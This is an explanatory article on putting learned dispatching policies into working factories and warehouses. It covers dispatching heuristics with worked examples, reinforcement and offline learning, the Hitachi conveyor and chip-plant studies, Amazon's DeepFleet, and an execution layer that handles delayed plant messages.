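# Deploying learned dispatching policies in working factories and warehouses

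## What dispatching is and how a policy learns it

Dispatching means choosing, moment by moment, what a resource in a factory or warehouse does next, such as which job a free machine takes, which storage point a pallet goes to, or which robot collects an order. A dispatching policy makes that choice based on the current state of the plant. The policy can be a hand-written rule (called a dispatching heuristic or priority rule) or a model trained on data.

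Hand-written rules are still the standard in practice, particularly in semiconductor plants, because they are simple and quick enough for real-time use, according to Kuhnle, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) in *Designing an adaptive production control system using reinforcement learning*. But the rules don't adapt when the plant changes, and setting them up takes someone who knows the plant well. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the policy, mostly with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Mayerhoff and Schmidt, in *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (2026), reviewed 196 such studies from 2018 to 2024 and found dispatching to be one of the main applications. A policy that does well in training still has to work in a running plant, alongside the existing software and staff.

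### Dispatching and scheduling

Mayerhoff and Schmidt define scheduling as creating a predictive, medium-term timetable, and dispatching as making an immediate decision when a resource becomes available, without projecting the sequence after it. A schedule drawn up on Monday might assign job 41 to a press at ten on Thursday. If the material for job 41 has not arrived by then, the dispatcher gives the press another job.

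Scheduling and dispatching have long been separate functions in factory software. *NIST Response to MES Request for Information* (Barkmeyer, Denno and colleagues, 1999), a paper from the US standards institute, lists them separately. In its description, the dispatch list changes in real time as events occur on the factory floor, and dispatching may alter the schedule it started from.

Many research papers on "job shop scheduling" train a policy that works like a dispatcher, building the schedule one operation at a time. However, the classical job shop problem fixes the whole set of jobs at the outset, while in a live plant new work keeps arriving.

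### Three heuristics on one queue

eCampusOntario's *Scheduling Challenges in Manufacturing*, a chapter of an open textbook, defines two of the commonest heuristics. Shortest processing time runs the quickest job first. Earliest due date runs the most urgent job first. The critical ratio combines both kinds of information. University of Kentucky's *Scheduling* notes give it as the time remaining before the due date divided by the remaining processing time, with the smallest ratio going first. A ratio below 1 means that the job will be late even if it starts at once.

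Suppose four jobs are waiting for one machine, with all times in hours from now.

| Job | Processing time | Due | Critical ratio now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| C | 9 | 12 | 1.33 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |

Each heuristic starts with a different job:

| Heuristic | Order | Finish times | Average finish | Worst lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest processing time | A, B, D, C | 2, 6, 11, 20 | 9.75 | 8 (job C) |
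| Earliest due date | B, D, C, A | 4, 9, 18, 20 | 12.75 | 6 (job C) |
| Critical ratio | C, B, D, A | 9, 13, 18, 20 | 15 | 8 (job D) |

Each job's critical ratio needs recalculating whenever the machine becomes free. When job C finishes at hour 9, job B is two hours overdue. Its ratio is −0.5, compared with 0.2 for D and 3 for A, so B goes next.

Part of the pattern in the table holds generally. As University of Houston's *Scheduling* notes explain, running the shortest jobs first minimises the average completion time, and sorting by due date minimises the maximum lateness. Both results assume one machine and a queue that is complete at the start. The critical ratio performs badly on average here, but it is the only one of the three heuristics that finishes job C on time, so it may be the right choice if C belongs to the plant's most important customer.

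Liberopoulos (2015), in *Production Planning*, classifies all three as "myopic" rules. They use no information about the next machine or the jobs about to arrive. This matters little on a single machine with a short queue, but it can hurt performance considerably where one queue feeds another, and a learned policy has room to improve on the rules there.

### The decision problem

To train a policy, researchers model dispatching as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state describes the plant at the moment of decision. The actions are the choices open at that moment. The transitions give the probability of each next state after each action, and the reward is a number that scores each step.

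In the queue above, the state is the clock plus the list of waiting jobs with their times and due dates, and the actions are A, B, C and D. Choosing C takes C off the list and moves the clock to hour 9. The reward might be minus the number of hours the finished job is late. In a real plant the transitions are uncertain, because machines break down and orders arrive unexpectedly.

The policy's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the period:

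R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

Because the objective is a sum over time, the best policy may choose an action with a poor immediate reward if it leads to better rewards later. Delayed effects also make learning hard. A pallet sent to a busy storage point may not cause a jam until minutes later, and the training method has to identify which of many earlier decisions caused it. Kuhnle and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

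The reward determines what the policy learns. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) train job shop policies to shorten the makespan, the time at which the last operation finishes. Their reward at each step is the makespan of the partial schedule before the action minus the makespan after it. When these rewards are summed over a whole schedule, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving a constant minus the final makespan. This reward works well for a shop with many machines. It would be useless for the four-job queue, because one machine needs 20 hours to finish the jobs in any order, so every policy would score the same.

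### Training in a simulator

Kuhnle and colleagues give three reasons not to train a policy by trial and error in a real plant: it is uneconomical, production runs too slowly to supply enough trials, and the policy's early decisions are bad enough to hurt output. They instead train it in a discrete-event simulation, a program that jumps from one event to the next (a machine finishes, an order arrives) without waiting for the time in between.

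In each round of training, the simulator presents a state, the policy picks an action, and the simulator computes the next state and the reward. After many rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The policy must sometimes try actions that currently look worse, because training would otherwise never reveal whether one of them is better.

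Training a policy in simulation requires a simulator good enough to learn from. Where the simulator differs from the plant, the policy may learn to exploit behavior that the plant doesn't have. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the simulation-to-reality gap.

### Learning from logs

Offline learning uses only records of past decisions. Each record contains the state, the action that the plant's old dispatcher took, the reward and the next state. Training needs no simulator and doesn't test new decisions on the shop floor. The difficulty is that the records don't show what would have happened if the dispatcher had acted differently.

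Van Remmerden and colleagues illustrate this with an operation that could run on any of three machines. The log records a reward of −3 for machine 1 and −5 for machine 2, but has no entry for machine 3. A simple learner lowers its estimates for machines 1 and 2, which leaves machine 3 looking best although it is actually the worst choice. In a simulator, the policy would try machine 3 and correct its estimate, but it can't do that with a fixed log. Conservative Q-learning, a common remedy, adds a penalty during training that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log.

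It is less clear what makes a log good. Van Remmerden and colleagues found that for job shops the variety of recorded decisions mattered more than their quality, and policies trained on random schedules could beat policies trained on the output of stronger methods. They attribute this to every step having a reward tied directly to the makespan and every schedule having the same number of steps, however bad it is. In *PORL*, Toro Diz, Hoss and Klarmann (2026) report less favorable results for learning from poor logs. They trained a policy in simulation on generic problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, then adjusted it offline on logs from a differently structured shop with 10 of each, with a penalty for straying far from the original policy. This hybrid came closer than offline learning alone to the best schedules an exact solver could find, and its lead grew as the logs got worse.

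The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because the algorithms differ. Both teams also generated their logs artificially, whereas a working plant does not normally dispatch at random. If a plant has run one fixed heuristic for years, its log contains many decisions but very little variety, which is the harder case according to both studies.

### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents an offline method that doesn't use value estimates. It treats a logged run as a sequence, as a language model treats text, and trains a transformer (the neural network design behind language models) to predict the next action. Each time step contributes three entries, which are the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward still to come in that run, which can be calculated for a finished run by adding up the remaining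 rewards.

In use, nobody knows the future return, so the user supplies a desired one. Suppose the reward is one point per pallet delivered and the target for the hour is 4,500. The model receives this target and the current state, and predicts the action that went with such a return in the logs. After the system has delivered 300 pallets, the model receives 4,200 as the target instead. In principle, the same model should imitate mediocre runs when the target is low and good ones when it is high.

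Chen and colleagues show in a small example how this method can do better than its training data. They trained a model only on random walks through a network of points. When they asked it for the highest possible return, which here meant the fewest steps, it produced shortest paths. The log need not contain any of these paths whole, because the model can join the start of one walk to the end of another. Researchers call this stitching. It does not always work, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as the method's central limitation.

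Van Remmerden and colleagues rule out such sequence models for job shops because the models require states and actions of fixed size, while the number of available jobs changes at every step. The models are better suited to a conveyor with a fixed set of destinations.

### The software between the office and the machines

A dispatching policy joins a stack of software that already runs the site. ISA-95, an international standard for connecting business and control systems, sorts a manufacturer's activities into levels, which OPC Foundation's *ISA-95* page summarises with their time frames:

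- Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, at level 4, handles business planning and logistics over days, weeks and months.
- Level 3 manages operations over periods from days down to seconds. In a factory the main system here is the manufacturing execution system (MES), which tracks jobs, releases them and records what was done. Detailed scheduling and work dispatching both belong to this level.
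- Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and similar devices, at level 2, control the machines with response times below a second.
- Sensors and actuators make up level 1, and the physical process itself is level 0.

Warehouses have a similar stack with different names. The warehouse management system (WMS) records stock, orders and task status. Below it, according to the trade association MHI's *What is WCS?*, a warehouse control system makes decisions for individual devices and directs the PLCs on conveyors, storage cranes and vehicles. MHI's *Warehouse Software* describes a newer product, the warehouse execution system, that sometimes takes over some functions of both.

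### The Hitachi conveyor

For example, *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse conveyor system studied at Hitachi America. The conveyor has three connected loops, 4 incoming points, 20 storage points and 6 outgoing points. When goods arrive at an incoming point, the system loads them onto an empty pallet and sends them to storage. Goods for customers travel on pallets from storage to an outgoing point. Both flows share the same 500 pallets.

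This sharing makes dispatching difficult. Each storage point can queue eight pallets. Any more that arrive circle on the belt, taking up space, until a place comes free. Meanwhile, another point may stand idle because no empty pallet reaches it. A destination that suits one load can therefore slow down the whole system.

The learned policy makes one kind of decision: which of the 20 storage points gets the load now at an incoming point. Customer demand determines which goods leave storage and where they go, and a heuristic steers empty pallets at the junctions towards the loop with the fewest pallets. The state consists of 44 numbers:

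- the number of pallets heading to each storage point (20 numbers)
- the number of pallets at the junctions going in each downstream direction (4 numbers)
- the inventory level at each storage point (20 numbers)

A companion paper by the same team, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024), instead describes the last group of inputs as the difference between outgoing and incoming pallets at each storage point. Anyone rebuilding the input from plant data would need to know which description is correct. The reward in both papers is total throughput, which counts goods entering storage as well as goods reaching the outgoing points.

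Each incoming point needs 500 to 550 decisions an hour, or about one every seven seconds. Because the points need decisions at different times, the Hitachi team gave each one its own Decision Transformer. Each model learned from roughly two million decisions made by a given heuristic over 4,000 simulated hours. Whether the model then beat that heuristic depended heavily on which heuristic it was. In the companion paper, policies for the same layout learned by trial and error in a simulator, with an existing heuristic making the decisions on every other time step to steer the search towards sensible behaviour.

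None of the published training data came from the real conveyor. Confidentiality rules prevented the team from using company records, so they built a simulator from the statistical patterns in those records. They then ran the simulator with heuristics that Hitachi had already tested on the real system, and checked that processing times and throughput matched. This makes the simulator a better basis than most invented test problems. But the check covered only those heuristics, and a learned policy may push the system into states that they never reached. The published experiments did not put a learned policy in control of the real conveyor, and the companion paper leaves deployment to future work.

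Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a company that can train a policy from logs, without a simulator, will often still want one for testing, since trying an unproven policy directly on the plant is too costly and risky. They also name three obstacles to deployment: integration with existing infrastructure, drift in the data after training, and edge cases. They suggest careful integration plans, platforms that monitor data in real time, and rules for handling exceptions, such as a data pipeline that keeps the policy's inputs and outputs within an acceptable range. They tested none of these remedies and discuss them in only two sentences.

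## Where learned dispatching is in live use and how much it may decide

A plant can let a learned policy choose the next job for every machine, or it can use the policy's output as one input to a conventional planner that makes the decision. Companies may describe both as dispatching with AI, although a bad output does far more damage in the first case. Reports of live use are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the policy is allowed to decide.

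### Four degrees of authority

A learned policy has the most authority when it chooses each job directly. Mayerhoff and Schmidt counted 91 learned dispatchers that select jobs, and 43 of them pick straight from the list of waiting jobs. At worst, such a policy picks the worst job on the list every time. In the four-job queue of the previous section, job B is due at hour 7. If the policy keeps passing it over, B runs last and finishes at hour 20, 13 hours late. In a live plant, where new work keeps arriving, B might never run. If no filter removes impossible jobs from the list, the policy may also choose one that the machine can't run.

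Another 39 of the 91 choose a heuristic, which then chooses the job. Switching among heuristics that engineers already trust can work well. Mayerhoff and Schmidt cite one study in which adaptive switching beat composite rules in 83.7% of test instances. But switching can also do worse than any one of the heuristics. In the earlier example, none of the three heuristics finishes a job more than 8 hours late when used alone. Suppose the policy applies shortest processing time twice, which runs A and B, and then switches to the critical ratio. At hour 6 the ratio is 0.67 for C and 0.8 for D, so C goes next and D finishes at hour 20, 10 hours late. No sequence of switches among the three heuristics does worse on this queue. Restricting the policy to approved heuristics therefore limits the harm, but the worst case can be worse than each heuristic's record suggests.

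A policy can also tune one parameter of a fixed heuristic. Norman, Dawadi and Yedidsion (2024), in *Yield Improvement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dispatch Rule Tuning*, note that heuristics in real chip plants are more complex than those in most academic papers because they have to balance several goals. Parameters usually set this balance, and staff adjust them from time to time, mostly from experience. A learned policy can adjust them every half hour. The worst it can do is choose the most harmful value the plant's limits allow and keep it there until someone notices. With a single parameter, engineers can simulate the whole range beforehand to see how bad the extremes are, which they can't do for every possible sequence of individual job choices.

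A learned model has the least authority when it only forecasts or suggests. It might predict where robots will get stuck, or give a planner a first draft of a schedule to optimise. If the forecast or draft is bad, the planner wastes time or produces a poor plan, but the plan still obeys every constraint the planner enforces.

This holds only if the planner can really overrule the model. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a test, which is whether any learned output fixes a choice or removes an option in a way that no later component can reverse. If none does, the system is "solver-led". If one does, authority is shared when a conventional procedure still decides other parts of the schedule, and the system is "model-led" when the conventional parts only decode, check or block the model's output.

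Liu and colleagues describe two configurations from a study by O'Malley and colleagues (2023). In one, a model gives a solver a starting schedule, which the solver may overwrite completely. In the other, the model first removes some of the possible actions and a conventional procedure evaluates the rest. Both configurations include a conventional procedure, but in the second, that procedure cannot recover the best action if the model has removed it.

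The same test shows that parameter tuning is riskier than it sounds. If a threshold prevents a job from starting now, the underlying heuristic cannot restore that option.

### Tuning a waiting threshold in a simulated chip plant

Norman and colleagues at the equipment maker Applied Materials give a detailed example of this third kind of authority. They simulated ten machines for ion implantation, the step in chip making that shoots charged atoms into silicon wafers. For most process steps, two of the ten machines produce a slightly higher yield of working chips. A lot, which is a group of wafers that travel together, can wait for one of those two machines, but waiting may make it late.

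The heuristic handles this trade-off with a threshold T. A lot may start on a free machine that is not high-yield for it only if its due date is T or less away. With T at three hours, a lot due in four hours has to wait for a high-yield machine, but an hour later it can run on any machine. A large T lets work start as fast as possible, while a small T keeps lots waiting for high-yield machines even if others are idle.

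Setting T to zero would be worse than setting it very high, which loses the plant little besides the yield benefit. With T at zero, a lot could not start on an ordinary machine until its due date, so every lot that didn't get a high-yield machine would be late.

The learned policy sets only T, once every 30 simulated minutes. The heuristic still ranks the lots by critical ratio. It also determines when a machine may change its energy setting, a change that takes two to three hours, and keeps the number of machines on high energy near a target of 30%. The policy's inputs describe the waiting lots, the lots due to arrive in the next two hours, and each machine's setup and next maintenance stop.

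The team judged on-time delivery much as a plant would judge an area manager. In each interval of 32 steps (16 hours), at least 95% of lots must finish on time, and the interval either passes or fails. The reward at step i is equivalent to

R_i = W_yield × (P_i / N_i) − W_otd × M_i

where N_i is the number of lots that start in the step, P_i is the number of those that start on a high-yield machine, and M_i is 1 if the step ends a failed interval and 0 otherwise. The delivery weight W_otd is 2,000 times W_yield. Over one interval the yield terms can add up to at most 32 times W_yield, so no gain in yield can pay for a failed interval. The policy has to learn to deliver on time first and then find as much yield as it can within that constraint.

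The baseline imitates a plant whose staff set T once a week. For each combination of arrival rate and maintenance level, the team searched for the constant T that passed every interval and put the most lots on high-yield machines. They then ran both methods on 150 newly generated models without maintenance and 150 with it.

| Time in maintenance | Lots per hour | Lots on high-yield machines, constant T | Lots on high-yield machines, learned T | Intervals passed, constant T | Intervals passed, learned T |
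|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21–23 | 38.9% | 41.5% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 8% | 13.6 | 33.3% | 39.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 11.3 | 29.9% | 44.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 8.2 | 34.7% | 52.6% | 100% | 99.2% |

The learned T put more lots on the better machines in every row, and both overall differences were statistically significant. But in the last row, the learned policy failed about three of the 400 intervals (50 runs of eight intervals each), while the constant T failed none.

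The gain in finished chips is also smaller than it looks in the table. Norman and colleagues put the yield differences between machines at a few percentage points or less. If the better machines' yield were two points higher, moving an extra 18% of lots to them would raise overall yield by about 0.4 points. That could still be worth a lot at a modern plant, where each wafer is expensive.

The average T barely differed between the two methods. In the runs without maintenance, it was 3.40 for the baseline and 3.28 for the policy. The simulation sets due dates at 13 times the processing time, or about 2.2 to 4.3 hours. If T is also in hours, as the lots' times to their due dates are, both averages fall within that range, and lots with short processing times would rarely wait under either method. The improvement seems to come from changing T at the right moments.

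Norman and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They predicted that a policy that reacts to changing conditions would gain more as disruption increased, and the relative improvement rose from 18% to 47% to 52% across the three maintenance levels. This is decent evidence, with two reservations. First, the policy's inputs include the hours until each machine's next maintenance stop, so it can prepare for the stop, which is easier than reacting to a sudden breakdown. Second, the baseline never changes T during a run. A hand-written formula that raised T whenever a queue grew might capture much of the same gain, but the experiment doesn't include one.

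The experiment also did not test the policy under conditions outside its training ranges. The team trained it on arrival rates between 21 and 23 lots per hour and tested it at 21, 22 and 23. They trained it on maintenance levels between 8% and 12% and tested it at 8%, 10% and 12%. The test models had new processing times and product mixes, but they came from the same ranges as the training models. A plant that lost three machines at once would be outside those ranges.

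### What the literature reviews found

Most of the research is at the same stage or an earlier one. Mayerhoff and Schmidt sorted their 196 studies into four levels of maturity:

- About 87% tested the policy only in simulation with synthetic data.
- About 10% used simulation with real industrial data, for example from car plants, shipyards and drug makers.
- About 3%, or around six studies, connected a policy trained in simulation to a physical testbed.
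- None had a policy controlling a live production system on its own, with continuous feedback, over sustained operation.

The headline improvements in this literature should be read with those levels in mind. In one study with automotive data, a learned policy raised throughput by 24.2% over the conventional scheduling procedure, but the study was at the second level, so the gain was simulated.

In some of the few testbed studies, researchers restricted what the policy could do once real hardware was involved. One team masked out infeasible actions, and another had its policy choose among heuristics as an additional safety layer. The equipment also imposed time limits, and in one study the policy had to answer in less than a second.

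The zero at the fourth level is a count of publications, so it could miss systems in live use. Mayerhoff and Schmidt included only peer-reviewed studies in English up to 2024, and a company that runs a learned dispatcher has little reason to publish a study of it. Their search terms all concerned production or manufacturing, so the count largely leaves out work on dispatching at companies such as DoorDash and Alibaba. The definition of the fourth level also excludes any system whose schedules a human planner can change before release, even if it runs every day for years.

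Liu and colleagues, whose literature search runs to August 2026, looked at a broader range of systems, including ones in which learning only assists an optimiser. They found operating use in several configurations, but their examples also show how little such reports usually establish. For Liang and colleagues (2022), they record that planners step in when the normal process fails. They cite Kim and colleagues (2024) for evidence of limited field use. Konstantelos and colleagues (2022) describe trial periods, automatic validation and monitoring, but Liu and colleagues could not tell from that account whether each finished schedule was independently checked before release.

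The two reviews therefore agree more than they first appear to. Learned components run in working plants, but neither review documents a learned policy that releases its own decisions over a long period, with a published measurement of the effect. Liu and colleagues warn explicitly against assuming that a system in operating use releases its decisions automatically, and they found no common basis for judging long-run performance in the field. They also selected their sources for relevance, so their collection can't show how common any type of deployment is.

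Adoption is slow more because of the difficulty of fitting a policy into a working plant than because of its score in simulation. Stöckermann and colleagues (2025) reviewed how such systems are validated and deployed in semiconductor manufacturing, and Liu and colleagues cite that review for its concerns about validation, transfer and monitoring. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching*, Hoss and Klarmann (2026) also describe industrial adoption as limited, and they list explainability, safety, fit with existing workflows and the role of operators among the conditions for success.

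Hoss and Klarmann also give one reason live results are hard to measure. Plants tend to record a failed or altered dispatch as a generic disturbance, without noting whether the cause was a bad decision by the policy, a machine fault, an inconsistency in the software or an operator's override. A before-and-after comparison of output therefore mixes the effects of all four.

### Amazon's robot fleet

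The largest potential example of live use is DeepFleet, a model Amazon has announced for coordinating the movement of its warehouse robots. Amazon has deployed a million of these robots across more than 300 sites, and it says DeepFleet will improve the fleet's travel time by 10%.

The accompanying research paper, *DEEPFLEET* (Agaskar, Siva and colleagues, 2025), instead compares four neural networks that predict how robots will move. The team trained the networks on production data from Amazon warehouses, using up to about five million robot-hours for a single network. They then tested the networks on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors, which they had held back from training. Each network received the recent state of a floor and predicted the next 60 seconds, and the team compared the prediction with what the robots had done.

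The best model overall uses data on the 30 robots nearest to each robot and the objects and floor positions around it. Its predicted paths were on average 8.7 metres from the real ones, after adjustment for differences in timing. For congestion, meaning the share of travel time that robots lose to other robots getting in the way, its relative error was 3.4%. If the true share were 20%, an error of that size would mean a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%. The weakest model, which represents the warehouse floor as an image, had a relative error of 187% on congestion.

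These are good predictions of a crowded system, and they could be valuable to a planner. But none of the models controlled a robot in the experiment, and it didn't measure whether travel times fall. The best model is a variant of the Decision Transformer described in the previous section. Its input alternates between states and actions but leaves out the return-to-go, so a user can't ask it for a better result than usual. It imitates how robots move under Amazon's existing coordination system. To shorten journeys, some other component has to use the predictions, for example by sending a robot around a predicted jam.

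Agaskar and colleagues list congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and proactive rescheduling as intended applications of DeepFleet, and say the warehouse applications are still under development. On the published evidence, DeepFleet therefore belongs with forecasting, the narrowest degree of authority. Amazon may have gone further since, or may have been running a separate system at the time.

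The 10% figure is hard to evaluate because the announcement mostly puts it in the future tense and gives no baseline, number of sites or method of measurement. The announcement also alternates between "travel efficiency" and travel time, which differ slightly, since a 10% cut in travel time would let each robot make about 11% more journeys. Amazon has the data to measure the gain, and a gain of that size is plausible in a crowded warehouse. But the figure is a company's claim about its own product, and the *DEEPFLEET* experiments neither support nor contradict it.

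### Applied Materials' product

Applied Materials sells factory software called SmartFactory to chip makers. *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company turned its RL research into part of that product. Some of these researchers also worked on the threshold experiment.

Their account mainly covers the infrastructure the policy needs. The system generates training scenarios from historical and current data in the plant's MES and trains the policy in a simulator spread over many servers. During training it saves copies of the policy at intervals, tests each on new scenarios, and keeps the best. It is also meant to detect when operating data have shifted and to retrain the policy if necessary. Operators start the process from a graphical interface and don't need to know machine learning. They can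 change the weights in the reward if, say, on-time delivery becomes more important than yield.

The division of authority is cautious. The trained policy sends a release plan to the plant's existing dispatching system, which remains between the policy and the machines. By the test of Liu and colleagues, however, it matters whether the dispatcher can depart from the plan or only carries it out, and Yedidsion and colleagues don't specify which. They also mention fail-safes against catastrophic failures but don't describe what triggers them or what happens next.

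The paper names no plant that uses the product and reports no live results. Its conclusion mentions tools that outperform existing scheduling techniques, but the team's only detailed numbers, such as those for the threshold T, come from simulation. The paper is good evidence that a major supplier considers the technology ready to sell and found the policy itself to be a small part of the work.

### The case for optimised scheduling

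Peter Lendermann, of the Singapore company D-SIMLAB Technologies, doubts that chip plants should be aiming for learned dispatching at all. In *About AI-Based Real-Time Dispatching as Compared to Optimized Scheduling in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024), he accepts that learned policies have beaten hand-written heuristics in realistic simulations, but finds this unsurprising because the policies take far more information into account.

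Lendermann's first objection is that training may not prepare a policy for rare situations. A chip plant can get into an enormous number of states. He asks how likely it is that training included a situation similar enough to the plant's current one, and whether it included enough examples to learn from. This is hardest to answer for unusual combinations of breakdowns and urgent orders, which is also when a good decision matters most.

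The second objection is to studies that compare learned policies only with simple heuristics. Lendermann argues that this is too easy a test because optimised scheduling is inherently superior to dispatching, learned or not, for three reasons. Scheduling searches many possible sequences for several groups of machines over a period ahead and picks the best one it finds. It can directly include constraints that dispatching handles only indirectly, such as limits on how long a lot may wait between two steps. It also needs no past experience, because it works from the plant's present state each time.

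D-SIMLAB has a commercial interest in which methods chip makers adopt, but that interest is mixed. Some of its employees co-wrote *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues, 2025), a study of learned dispatching led from the chip maker Infineon. Whether the objections are sound doesn't depend on the company's interest.

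A neural network can often handle a state that lies between the ones it has seen, so training need not include every situation. But nothing guarantees that it will make sensible decisions outside the training range, and the test by Norman and colleagues doesn't show that it will, because all the test conditions were inside that range.

The second objection is partly overstated. Lendermann's description of real-time dispatching as a sequence of independent local optima fits a myopic heuristic but not an RL policy, which is trained on the return. However, the policy learns a decision's later effects only from what usually happens, whereas a scheduler can look at the particular lots on their way.

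Advocates of learned dispatching usually reply that it is fast. Lendermann concedes that the one real drawback of scheduling is the time it takes to generate a schedule, because random events can make the schedule out of date. In his example, a lot passes a measurement 95% of the time and goes back for rework 5% of the time, and the schedule is built on the more likely outcome. If a schedule depends on ten such independent measurements, the chance that all ten go as assumed is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

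A trained policy can decide again from the new state. Mayerhoff and Schmidt collected several comparisons of computing time. One learned system produced a production plan in 84 seconds, while simulated annealing, a general-purpose search method, took three hours. Another reached 98% of simulated annealing's solution quality in 2% of the time. Exact solvers did very well on small problems but slowed down as the problems grew. On the larger problems, the learned policies stayed fast and reached 93% to 100% of the solver's performance.

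These numbers weaken the claim that scheduling is always better, but they don't show the opposite. Liu and colleagues point out that the time a model takes to produce an output is only part of the system's response time, because the system also has to check and release the decision. Three hours is also a slow baseline, since a plant could repair only the affected part of a schedule after a breakdown, or stop the search early and use the best schedule found so far.

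How much a scheduler's speed matters depends on the plant. At the Hitachi conveyor described earlier, each incoming point needs a decision about every seven seconds, so a scheduler that takes minutes would be too slow. An implantation machine works on a lot for 10 to 20 minutes, which leaves time for a fair amount of search. A useful comparison of learning and optimisation would give both methods the same plant, the same breakdowns and the same deadline for each decision. Liu and colleagues found no evidence for an overall ranking of the two as complete systems.

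Lendermann proposes combining learning with scheduling. A model would learn which changes tend to improve a schedule, and the scheduler would try those first. The search would then need fewer iterations, which would reduce the delay that is a drawback of scheduling. As long as the scheduler evaluates each candidate and can still try others, a bad suggestion slows the search, but the scheduler still chooses the schedule.

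## Connecting the policy to existing plant software

A learned policy and an optimising scheduler both decide from a description of the plant's current state. A simulator provides a complete description in which every part refers to the same instant. In a running plant, software has to assemble the description from messages that separate systems send at different times, so it may combine conditions that never existed together.

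### Why the live state is never complete

The simplest fault is delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, writes it as

o_t = s_(t−τ)

where s is the true state, o_t is the observation that the policy receives at time t, and τ is the delay. The policy chooses an action for the plant as it was τ ago. In practice, τ differs between sources and changes over time. A light barrier on a conveyor may report within milliseconds, while a stock correction typed into the ERP system may take minutes to reach the MES.

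*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) points out that random delays can also cause several states to arrive at once or out of order. Factory equipment can cause this by storing messages. Many chip-making machines communicate through GEM, an interface standard from the industry association SEMI. Cimetrix, which supplies such connections, explains that a GEM machine can queue its messages when the link fails and deliver them when the link returns, a function called spooling. The message that a lot finished at 9:10 may then arrive at 9:40, after an operator has entered the result by hand. Software that treats every message as a new event would count the lot twice.

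The queue also has a limit. ManualsLib's *Spool common settings*, a page from an equipment manual, gives two options for a full queue. The machine can discard new messages or overwrite stored ones, and in both cases some events never arrive.

Wireless links lose messages too. VDA 5050, published by the German automotive association VDA, is an interface between mobile robots and their fleet control software. The current version, *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), specifies that robots send state messages on a best-effort basis, once and without confirmation. They send one at each relevant event and at least every 30 seconds. If a message is lost and no new event triggers another, the fleet control's information may be half a minute old. At the pace of the Hitachi conveyor, an incoming point would need about four decisions in that time. Messages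 about the connection itself use a stricter setting that delivers them at least once, so they can arrive twice.

Systems can hold conflicting data even when every message arrives. If a worker moves a pallet away from a press without scanning it, the MES may still list the job as waiting there. A sensor can confirm that a pallet is at the press, but not whether the quality department has blocked it.

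### From one late message to a wrong dispatch

Suppose the machine serving the four-job queue from the first section becomes free at 10:00:00. Two seconds earlier, an inspector found a fault in job B's material and entered a hold in the quality system. The message takes five seconds to reach the MES.

At 10:00:00 the dispatching software reads the state, which still shows B as free to run. The policy picks B because it is due first, and the software sends the command at 10:00:01. The hold on B arrives at 10:00:03. If nobody stops the job, the machine processes faulty material for four hours. Jobs D, C and A then each finish four hours later, at hours 9, 18 and 20, which makes C six hours late instead of two and A five hours late instead of one.

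The policy's choice was sensible given the information it had. More training in a simulator with instant updates would not have prevented the error. But if the plant's log records only a failed dispatch, the policy will appear to have chosen badly.

### The execution layer

Hoss and Klarmann propose a software layer between the policy and the MES to handle such cases. It works with any dispatcher, learned or hand-written.

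The layer first collects incoming messages in an event cache, a store in fast memory that holds the latest information from machines, sensors, the MES and the ERP system in a common format. The policy never reads the cache directly.

When a machine becomes free, the layer resolves conflicting timestamps and copies the current state into a snapshot that stays fixed while the policy decides. Without the snapshot, the policy might read job B's status before an update and job D's after it, and so compare the two jobs using information from different moments. The snapshot can still be incomplete, and in the example it would be missing the hold on job B.

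Next, the layer works out which jobs the policy may choose from:

J_cand = J_phys ∩ J_sys

J_phys is the set of physically feasible jobs, and J_sys is the set that the MES and ERP system permit. The candidate set J_cand contains the jobs in both. Suppose the material for jobs A, B and D is at the machine, and the MES has released jobs B, C and D. The policy may choose only B or D, because A has not been released and the material for C is not at the machine. An action mask, covered later, can enforce this limit inside the policy.

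Permission can depend on the machine as well as the job. Cimetrix's *Industry News, Trends and Technology, and Standards Updates* describes a GEM control state that prohibits remote commands to start processing or cause physical movement, so a dispatch command can't start a machine in that state even if it is idle and working properly.

The layer then sends the policy a request containing the snapshot, the free machine and the candidate set. The policy returns a job, and the layer translates this choice into a command for the MES.

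The layer monitors incoming messages for critical updates until it commits the command. If an update invalidates the decision, the layer cancels it, discards the snapshot and starts again with a new one. If the hold on B had arrived half a second after the snapshot, the layer would have stopped the job in time and offered the policy only D. In a very busy plant, updates could cancel one decision after another while the machine stands idle. Hoss and Klarmann suggest limiting the policy's computing time, restricting which updates count as critical, and switching to a fallback dispatcher if necessary.

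Finally, the layer stores a record of each decision with four entries:

- the job that the policy intended to run
- the system response, meaning whether the MES or ERP system accepted, rejected or changed the command
- the physical outcome on the shop floor
- any human intervention

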